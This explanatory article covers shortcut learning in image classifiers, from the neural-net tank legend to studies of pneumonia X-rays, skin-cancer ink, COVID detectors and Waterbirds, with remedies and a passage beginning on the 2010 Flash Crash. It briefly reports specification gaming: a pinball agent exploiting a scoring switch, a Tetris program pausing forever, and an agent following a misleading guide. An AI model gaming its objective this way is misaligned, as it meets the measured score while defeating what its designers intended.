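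Some versions of the story confuse overfitting with learning the weather. As Branwen notes, the network in these versions fails on held-out photographs, which is a symptom of overfitting, but the teller blames the weather. If those photographs came from the same days as the rest, a network that recognised the weather would have passed.

The engineers behind the 1966 machine adjusted its weights until it made no errors on the training images, including the poor examples. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* lists "over-training" as a possible cause of the machine's later mistakes.

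Branwen thinks that large and varied collections of images make shortcuts like the weather less likely to succeed, and would like people to replace the tank story with documented cases of biased datasets.

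## Image classifiers that used the wrong cue

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made the mistake in the tank story himself. For a project on recognising insects, student workers photographed specimens from 54 classes in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels behind its answers showed it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

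*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces Dietterich's first-hand account, which has no figures, unlike the published studies of X-rays, moles, horses and wildlife. Researchers in those studies tested the classifier on data from another source, highlighted the pixels that drove its output, or edited the image to add or remove the suspected cue.

### Testing on data from another source

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University's hospital network. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff used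 for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's images were also labeled positive when the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The researchers measured performance by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

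A network trained on combined NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. But a rule that ignored image content and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image scored 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. For a score with only two values, the AUC is the average of those two shares, or roughly 0.86.

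The 0.931 was inflated because the test mixed images from Mount Sinai and the NIH, which let the network score higher by telling the two systems apart. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so the drop to 0.815 doesn't mean that Indiana's images were especially hard to classify.

A separate network, trained to identify which hospital system an image came from, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. It used the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but it didn't need it. In a sample of NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were enough on their own to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

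This proved that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues therefore built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each system and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
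| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on the mixed test and the worse it did at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, but the mixed-test figures are much more precise. This experiment is the study's best evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut.

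*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a similar test with wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one place and takes pictures when heat or motion triggers it, so its background hardly changes. The researchers used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the places, then tested it on pictures from other days at those places and from nine new places. It misidentified the animal in 19% of pictures from the familiar places and 41% from the new ones, although the overall mix of species was similar.

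The scenery contributed to the network's errors at new places. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on pictures cropped to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones, and the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to about 11. Even with most of the background gone, the error rate was still more than twice as high at the new places. The places also differed in lighting and type of camera, and the study does not separate these influences. A test on new data can therefore show that a classifier fails without identifying the cue it used.

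Such a test can also miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung therefore also show a drain, which is easier to detect than the collapse. A network that detected drains could pass a test at any hospital that uses the same treatment, but it might miss emergency department patients not yet treated.

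### Highlighting the pixels behind an answer

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used heat maps to find which parts of a picture a classifier relied on. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to subtle facial expressions, and it could not answer when it couldn't see the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

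Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the classifier's output to the picture. It divides the output f(x) among the pixels, so that their relevance scores add up to it:

Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Suppose a picture gets a horse score of 8, and the pixels of a small caption receive 6 of those points. The method then attributes three-quarters of the score to the caption.

A Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier that isn't a neural network, was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised held-out horse pictures well, but for some of them, a heat map of the areas that influenced its classification was strongest in the lower left corner, over a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags were distinctive of horses.

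Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the model's response. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". A neural network trained on the same collection relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely affected it.

But the neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of their pictures. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others, and for aeroplanes this padding was usually plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. They found it only with a program that groups similar heat maps, which makes an unusual group stand out.

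The same program also showed that the horse classifier used the horse and rider in some pictures, the tag in others, and the hurdles and other surroundings in a third group. The popular summary that it "only read the tag" would therefore be wrong.

Heat maps can reveal exploits in games too. A network that played Atari Pinball scored above human level, and the maps showed that it did not use the flippers. Instead, it nudged the table to keep the ball rolling back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, although a real pinball machine would have registered a tilt after a few hard shoves.

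A heat map shows which part of an image a classifier relies on, but people still have to work out what it uses there. If the map highlights the lungs in an X-ray, the cue could be disease or the image's contrast. A cue that affects the whole image equally, such as overall brightness, may have no particular location to highlight. Each map also usually explains only one image, so the value of heat maps depends on how many maps people examine. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) found that groups developing COVID-19 detectors had reported only one to three maps each.

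### The husky classifier that was bad on purpose

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro and colleagues "intentionally" trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* identifies this experiment as the source of a popular story in which a neural network meant to tell wolves from dogs learned to recognise snow, and quotes a 2017 article that presents this as an accident.

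"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a test of LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by approximating the classifier near that example with a much simpler model. Researchers showed 27 graduate students ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. Eight were correct, but it labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. At first, ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow or background. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

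The sample was small, but the result suggests that explanations help people notice a shortcut. It does not show how often classifiers learn shortcuts by accident, because the researchers planted this one.

The same paper describes a real shortcut that gets much less attention. A classifier had to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, where headers and authors' names often reveal the answer. It got 94.0% right on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading features, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the posts but rose to 69.0% on the websites. Choosing between the two versions by their scores on the posts would therefore have meant picking the one that did worse on the websites.

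*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) finds that an image classifier had unintentionally come to rely partly on grass and the tops of people's heads to tell Siberian huskies from Alaskan malamutes. Inserting a person into the corner of sixty pictures cut the average husky score from 0.377 to 0.265, level with the malamute score. Inserting a blank patch instead reduced it only to 0.342.

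### Adding and removing the suspected cue

The blank patch was a control, because covering part of a picture can change the output whatever the patch contains. Winkler and colleagues avoided pasting altogether by changing the scene in front of the camera. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), they tested a neural network for recognising melanoma that was approved as a medical device in Europe. Doctors sometimes mark suspicious moles with gentian violet, a purple ink. The researchers photographed the same 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without the ink, and also cropped the pictures to remove the markings:

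| Pictures | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink added 41 false alarms. Each mole was compared with itself, with and without ink, so differences between patients can't explain the increase. The AUC fell much less, because the ink raised the network's scores but left most melanomas ranked above most harmless moles. A higher cut-off would have prevented some of the false alarms, but a cut-off chosen for inked pictures might miss melanomas in pictures without ink.

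The classifier also did better on the cropped pictures than on those that never had ink, so the ink cannot be the whole explanation. Besides removing the ink, cropping removes the surrounding skin and makes the mole fill more of the picture, and either change might have helped.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma pictures among the network's roughly 120,000 training images. Branwen doubts that the result shows a fault. If doctors mostly mark moles that worry them, ink is useful evidence of melanoma, and a network that uses it may do better in real clinics. He would like a field trial that follows patients until doctors know which moles were malignant.

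That is a fair criticism of what the experiment can establish about performance in clinics. But if a network raises its score because a doctor is already worried, its advice is less independent of that doctor's judgment than its accuracy suggests. Press reports that Branwen quotes describe a similar problem in another skin cancer classifier, which was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that concern them.

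The main weakness of editing is that it only tests a cue somebody already suspects. Winkler and colleagues drew on skin with purple ink, which would not have revealed a problem with rulers.

### COVID-19 detectors tested in all three ways

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could accurately detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way and examined them with all three methods combined.

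In the training data, the 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from a public collection of images from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 without it came from the NIH. A classifier could therefore predict these diagnoses perfectly from any consistent difference between the two collections, without detecting signs of disease.

The networks did well on held-out X-rays from these collections but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers considered whether the networks were too complex, but simpler models had the same problem. They also wondered whether the Spanish patients who had tested positive showed fewer signs of the disease on their X-rays, but the gap remained when they counted only patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

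Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers for left and right, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the image. To see whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The swap divided the network's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image (a fall of 5.63 in the log odds) and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one (a rise of 13.85). In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

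These figures come from one pair of images, so the typical effect could be much smaller. In another test, the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection. This multiplied the odds by about 700.

To find cues they had not thought of, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative network to make COVID-negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the markers and the edges, but also how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of COVID-19. This technique reveals differences between two collections of images, but a classifier may not use all of them. The classifiers usually changed their predictions to match the altered images, so they were using at least some of these differences.

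DeGrave and colleagues warn that the test on Spanish X-rays probably made the networks look better than they were. In both datasets, patients' positions differed in similar ways between the positive and negative images, so a network that relied on position would have kept some of its accuracy on the Spanish X-rays. They conclude that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

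Choosing more similar sources did not solve the problem. A network trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish region also did well on held-out images but badly on the other dataset. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the hospitals had collected them in different periods.

### Exposure, contrast and camera settings

The network in the tank story supposedly just measured brightness, but none of these classifiers did. In the closest documented cases, the cue came from the equipment that took the image or the software that processed it.

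At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. It made no mistakes on 6,254 held-out images. The wards used Konica Minolta scanners. The emergency department used Fujifilm scanners, and the hospital stored their images with black and white reversed, so air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

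Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% of patients with portable X-rays) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the reversed shades carried some information about the disease. Zech and colleagues did not test whether their pneumonia detector used that information. The images also had distinctive text that revealed the department.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looks for such cues in the data itself. A "shortcut detective" is a network that tests for one cue. If its output separates the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones, a classifier could use the same cue as a shortcut. In COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, both sharpness and contrast could serve as shortcuts. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed neither shortcut.

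DeGrave and colleagues took their positive Spanish X-rays from one of those three and paired them with negative images from elsewhere. The cues they found included markers and positioning, so the two results are compatible. Finding no difference in sharpness or contrast does not rule out other shortcuts.

Some of the cameras that took Beery and colleagues' wildlife pictures used infrared light at night, and others used a white flash. This difference may have contributed to the errors at new locations, but nobody measured how much.

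### How common the fault is

Nobody has reliably estimated how many image classifiers have learned a harmful shortcut. American regulators have approved hundreds of medical systems based on machine learning, but DeGrave writes that it is unknown how much they depend on misleading correlations. Researchers have rarely examined medical systems with enough heat maps, edited images and expert help to find out.

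Branwen argues that the problem is real but not particularly common or serious. Neural networks often work in new settings, and he thinks that if the fault were common, there would be many examples of useless systems in real use. Ordinary tests exposed most of the real cases he lists. In a contest to identify fish, for example, a network could predict the species from the boat the photograph was taken on, but it failed on the contest's validation images.

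He also cites Torralba and Efros's 2011 comparison of image collections, in which a car classifier's accuracy fell from 57% on the collection it was trained on to 36% on another. This was a large loss, but the classifier could still recognise some cars. Classifiers in the later studies also kept some of their ability in new settings. Beery and colleagues' network still identified 59% of the animals at new places, and the pneumonia detector did much better than chance at Indiana.

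However, partial failure is harder to notice than complete failure, so the lack of famous disasters is weak evidence that shortcuts are rare. Branwen also expects networks first trained on a large, general collection of photographs to be less vulnerable, but the networks of Zech, DeGrave and Beery were all trained that way.

More recent results show that accuracy can still fall when the data change, though this does not always mean the classifier used a shortcut. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a COVID-19 detector on two sets of X-rays, collected at the same institution over overlapping periods, in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. A different mix of patients could have caused the drop without any misleading cue.

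Wildlife researchers are testing larger changes. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates a model on the pictures from the American Southwest and others from the African savanna, where the landscape, the cameras and many of the animals differ. Beery and colleagues had kept to one region so that the species would stay the same while the background changed.

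## Why classifiers learn shortcuts, and what removes them

The pneumonia detector and the wildlife classifier did well on held-out images and worse on images from other places. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on the training images and on new images from the same source, but fails when conditions change. An overfitted rule fails on new images even from the same source, while the intended rule works in all three cases.

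They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left corner, and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network could have used shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when position no longer predicted the answer. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture and could not have taken this shortcut, though it might still have used the number of white pixels.

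As with specification gaming, the definition depends on what somebody intended, which Geirhos and colleagues admit is "in the eye of the beholder".

### When the background is the better cue

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels in a set of photographs, half of cows and half of camels. The animal's shape gives the right answer for only 90% of the photographs, because some animals are blurred or half hidden. The background, grass or sand, gives the right answer for 95%.

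| What the classifier uses | New photographs from the same source | Background unrelated to the animal | Link reversed (cows mostly on sand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Training and the held-out test both measure performance under the conditions in the first column, where the background is five points better. Training therefore pushes the network to rely on the background.

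Using both cues doesn't make the network more accurate. The background is right with odds of 19 to 1 and the shape with odds of 9 to 1. If the two cues go wrong independently, the odds are 19 to 9 that the background is right when they disagree. The most accurate classifier for this source therefore follows the background in every conflict, uses the shape only to adjust its confidence, and gets the same 95%, 50% and 5% as one that ignores the animal.

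D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a structural failure in which no classifier can both ignore the misleading cue and get the best possible score. One of their examples is the ink around suspicious moles. A doctor may have drawn it because of something the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier has to use the ink to get the best score.

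### A preference for simple features

Networks sometimes rely on the simpler cue even when it is less accurate. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the two classes using that feature alone. If all the dark pictures are in one class and all the bright ones in the other, one cut is enough. If the classes alternate in seven bands from dark to bright, it takes six.

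Researchers built artificial data with one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and several seven-band features that were always right. Their networks scored about 95% on new data. Scrambling the simple feature reduced this to 50%, while scrambling all the complex ones made no difference. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100%, which shows that they were able to learn the complex ones.

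Four standard image networks also learned a shortcut from pictures that had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart 95.4% of the time when trained on the photographs alone. Combining several networks did not remove the shortcut.

This evidence comes from data designed to keep the features separate. Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real shortcuts, such as backgrounds, are simple in the same sense. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such studies used semi-synthetic data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

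### Many models with the same score

In the tank story, a rule based on the weather and a rule based on tanks would both have scored 100% on the held-out photographs. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the network's initial parameters, can affect which of these models it produces.

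They tested this by training ten copies of a classifier that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from that camera did not easily explain the difference. If the training data had forced every copy into the same mistake, they should all have failed in the same way.

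They found a similar pattern with ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Pairs of networks trained the same way disagreed on about 25% of ImageNet test pictures, but on 51% of pictures of the same classes from ObjectNet, which varies the background, rotation and viewpoint. Some of this increase is expected, because the networks make more mistakes on ObjectNet and two wrong answers often differ.

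Underspecification also means that a model may be able to score well without a shortcut. In copies of the language model BERT trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, the correlation between the copies' judgments and human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and the real share of women in those jobs varied much more, from 0.3 to 0.7. A designer could therefore choose a copy with weaker stereotypes and lose little performance, but would have to measure the stereotypes first.

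### Breaking the link in the data

The most direct remedy is to photograph cows on sand and camels on grass. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark that shows how much such pictures matter. It consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto pictures of land or water. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. The background therefore predicts the right label for 95% of the images, as in the cow and camel example. Researchers report accuracy for the worst of the four groups, because a classifier can fail on the small groups and still have a high average.

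In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) varied how often the background matched the bird in the training pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 38.4% when the background always matched. It rose to 73.8% when 5% of the pictures were counterexamples, and to 91.9% when half were.

The difficulty of the training examples matters as well as the number of counterexamples. *Mind the Tail* (2026) compares ways of choosing a subset of Waterbirds for training. A random subset gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and including more counterexamples raised this to 63.7%. With the same mix of groups, choosing difficult examples gave 52.2% and choosing easy ones gave 64.0%.

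Designers who can't collect new pictures can alter the ones they have, which is called data augmentation. Randomly brightening and darkening photographs makes brightness a poor guide to the label, and would have helped against the supposed fault of the tank detector. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) applies the idea to backgrounds. It also tests a version of Waterbirds without any counterexamples, on which nearly all the competing methods did worse than on the standard version. Augmentation requires someone to decide which properties of a picture should not matter.

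### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so 56 waterbirds on land hardly count among 4,795. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the sum covers the n_g training images in group g. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses.

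At first this raised worst-group accuracy only from 60.0% to 76.9%. The network fitted every training image perfectly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so no group had much loss left to reduce. The researchers stopped the network from fitting the training set so closely, either by penalising large parameters or by ending training early. Combined with an extra allowance for small groups, this raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4%.

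A simpler method, showing pictures from each group to the network equally often, reached 88.0%. On a language task, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can recognise the birds even when its answers mostly follow the background. They took the network that had seen no counterexamples and tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%.

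The last layer of such a network multiplies each feature zⱼ by a weight wⱼ, then adds up the results and a constant b to get Σ wⱼzⱼ + b. In these networks, it gave too much weight to background features. The researchers retrained only the last layer's weights, using a small held-out set in which all four groups were equally common. This takes little computing and remains a strong method. *SAGE* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 92.9%, compared with 89.9% for group DRO.

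| Method | Group labels needed for training | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (Sagawa and colleagues) | None | 63.7% | 97.0% |
| Equal sampling of groups (Sagawa and colleagues) | All training images | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | All training images | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining (*SAGE*) | A small balanced set | 92.9% | 93.3% |

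Shah and colleagues found that networks ignore complex features, but they examined only the networks' answers. Kirichenko and colleagues also examined the features inside the networks, so the two results need not conflict. On pictures made of two stacked images, they could often recover the complex feature from networks whose answers ignored it. Recovery was less successful when a digit perfectly predicted the vehicle below it. The Waterbirds networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, so they already had useful features for recognising objects.

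Researchers still disagree about how often the last layer causes a network to rely on shortcuts. *HSFM* (2026) shares the view that the problem often lies in the decision rule rather than in missing features. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks can discard important information before the last layer. Retraining a classifier on features from every layer significantly improved results on several benchmarks.

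### Knowing the shortcut in advance

Group DRO and last-layer retraining both require someone to identify the shortcut first. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes that retraining requires a balanced dataset unaffected by the misleading cue. Nobody would have sorted Dietterich's insect photographs by the pattern of bubbles in the alcohol before the heat map revealed that the classifier was using it.

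Some methods try to infer the groups from the data, for example by treating the images a first network gets wrong as likely counterexamples. Kirichenko and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that such methods still relied on a validation set with many counterexamples to tune their settings. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also compares methods that use no group labels at all.

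Another approach is to train on some shortcuts and hope that the benefit extends to others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 misleading patterns from realistic questions about images. Fifteen large vision-language models, which process images and text, often relied on these patterns. Further training on synthetic examples helped the models with patterns absent from that training, but reduced their overall performance.

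### Whether scale and variety are enough

In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen argues that large, varied datasets reduce shortcut learning. A shortcut that works for one class will rarely work for a thousand, and pictures from many people, places and cameras share fewer accidental cues. Geirhos and colleagues argue that many shortcuts come from the world itself. Cows often stand on grass, so a larger collection of ordinary photographs will contain more cows on grass, and the grass will remain a usable cue.

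Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested both positions on 194 public models. One test, CelebA, asks whether a celebrity's hair is blond, and gender is a potential shortcut because few of the men are blond. The other, UrbanCars, asks whether a car is a city or a country type, and has two potential shortcuts, the background and an extra object such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated:

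| | Overall accuracy on ImageNet | Worst group on CelebA | Worst group on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Models trained on more data did better even when there were two shortcuts, which fits Branwen's argument. Larger networks did not reliably help. When the researchers compared models that differed only in size, the larger model did better on the worst UrbanCars group in about half the comparisons, but was 4.2 points worse on average.

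Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection with gains of up to 25 points, but their averages support this less clearly. Models trained on the filtered and unfiltered versions of one pool of a billion images both averaged 62.0% on the worst UrbanCars group, though those trained on the filtered version did much better on CelebA. The 25-point gap is between models trained on two unrelated collections, and those models may differ in other ways.

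A model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it relies on shortcuts. Two models had about 83% accuracy on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 86.4% and 31.2%. The largest model in the study had 3.6 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for much larger ones.

Branwen also thinks biased data is a self-limiting problem, because a system's mistakes in use become new training examples. This works if somebody notices the mistakes and labels them correctly. A missed case of pneumonia becomes a useful counterexample only after a doctor finds it and the record reaches the developers.

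### Specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation

A shortcut satisfies the labelled examples and the held-out test without achieving the intended result, which matches the 2020 definition of specification gaming. Geirhos and colleagues draw a similar connection by listing reward hacking among their examples of shortcut learning. They mention a program that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing.

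But the labels were usually correct. Every photograph labelled "cow" did contain a cow, and the network still learned something else. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, which Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe as a system's capabilities carrying over to new conditions while its goal does not. In their example, an agent was correctly rewarded throughout for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that did so. When the expert was replaced with an agent that took the wrong order, it kept following and collected penalties.

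Goal misgeneralisation can occur in any learning system, according to the post. That would include image classifiers, though it may seem odd to say they have goals. One example is a language model that had learned to ask for the values of unknown variables before solving a sum. When there were no unknowns, it still asked questions like "What's 6?"

Which of the two terms applies depends on whether the selection of examples is part of the specification. If it is, a collection without cows on sand is a faulty specification. The sphere agent's training, which never included a bad guide, is then faulty for the same reason, and almost no cases are left to count as goal misgeneralisation. If it isn't, every shortcut learned from correct labels is goal misgeneralisation, even when the designers' own test gave the shortcut a higher score.

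It is more useful to compare how the shortcut and the intended rule score on the designers' test. If the shortcut scores higher, as with the cows and camels, it is reasonable to call it specification gaming, because better optimisation would strengthen the shortcut. If they tie, as in the tank story, the test favours neither, and goal misgeneralisation is the better description. In the artificial data with the seven-band features, the intended rule would have scored five points higher, so those networks had found a poor solution.

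By this standard, the shortcut in Waterbirds is specification gaming. Ordinary training reaches 97.0% average accuracy and group DRO reaches 93.5%, so an engineer who chose by that measure would pick the ordinarily trained network, which misclassifies more than a third of its worst group.

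## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The trading program at the centre of the Flash Crash followed a fixed rule. Unlike the image classifiers, it had no score and did not learn. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the fund manager Waddell & Reed used it to sell about $4.1 billion of stock index futures in roughly 20 minutes. During the sale, American share prices fell by 5 to 6% in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Traders now use "flash crash" to mean a very fast fall that largely reverses within minutes or hours.

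Regulators concluded that this sale set off the crash. Several economists, a market data firm and the exchange that handled the sale have disputed parts of that account.

### Order books and execution algorithms

Waddell & Reed sold E-minis, futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 at the time. The seller gains $50 per contract for every point the index falls, so a fund that owns shares can hedge against losses by selling E-minis. Waddell & Reed said it was hedging, as Barr (2010) reported in *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm?* CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, put the seller's whole portfolio at $75 billion.

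E-minis trade through an electronic order book, a list of offers to buy or sell that no one has accepted yet. Suppose the book holds offers to buy 300 contracts at 1,100 points, 500 at 1,099.75 and 400 at 1,099.50. Someone who sells 1,000 contracts at once uses up the first two offers and half of the third, which lowers the best remaining price by half a point. If the book held a hundredth as many contracts, the same sale would push the price down much further. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts quickly without moving the price much.

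The impatient seller in this example takes liquidity from the book. A patient seller can instead add an offer to the list and wait for a buyer. This passive order supplies liquidity but may take a long time to fill.

A single order to sell 75,000 contracts could use up all the buy orders in the market. Large investors therefore use execution algorithms, programs that split a large order into small ones and send them to the market according to a fixed rule. The rule may spread the sales evenly over an afternoon or tie them to how much everyone else is trading.

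High-frequency traders use fast computers to buy and sell all day, and rarely hold a large position for long. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) looked for accounts that traded a lot but kept their holdings small, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. More than 15,000 accounts traded E-minis that week, but these 16 accounted for about a third of the volume on the three days before the crash. They did not have to keep trading if conditions became difficult.

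### From 2:32 to 3:08

The staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko and colleagues quote the central passages.

Investors were already nervous about the debt crisis in Greece, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 300 points. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, Waddell & Reed's program began to sell 75,000 E-minis. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". The sale produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year.

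High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts at first, as did investors who wanted to keep them. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis while selling shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders soon wanted to sell what they had bought. From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the E-mini fell by about 3%. With few other buyers left, these firms began rapidly buying and reselling contracts among themselves, which the report compared to a game of hot potato. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, nearly half the total volume, but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

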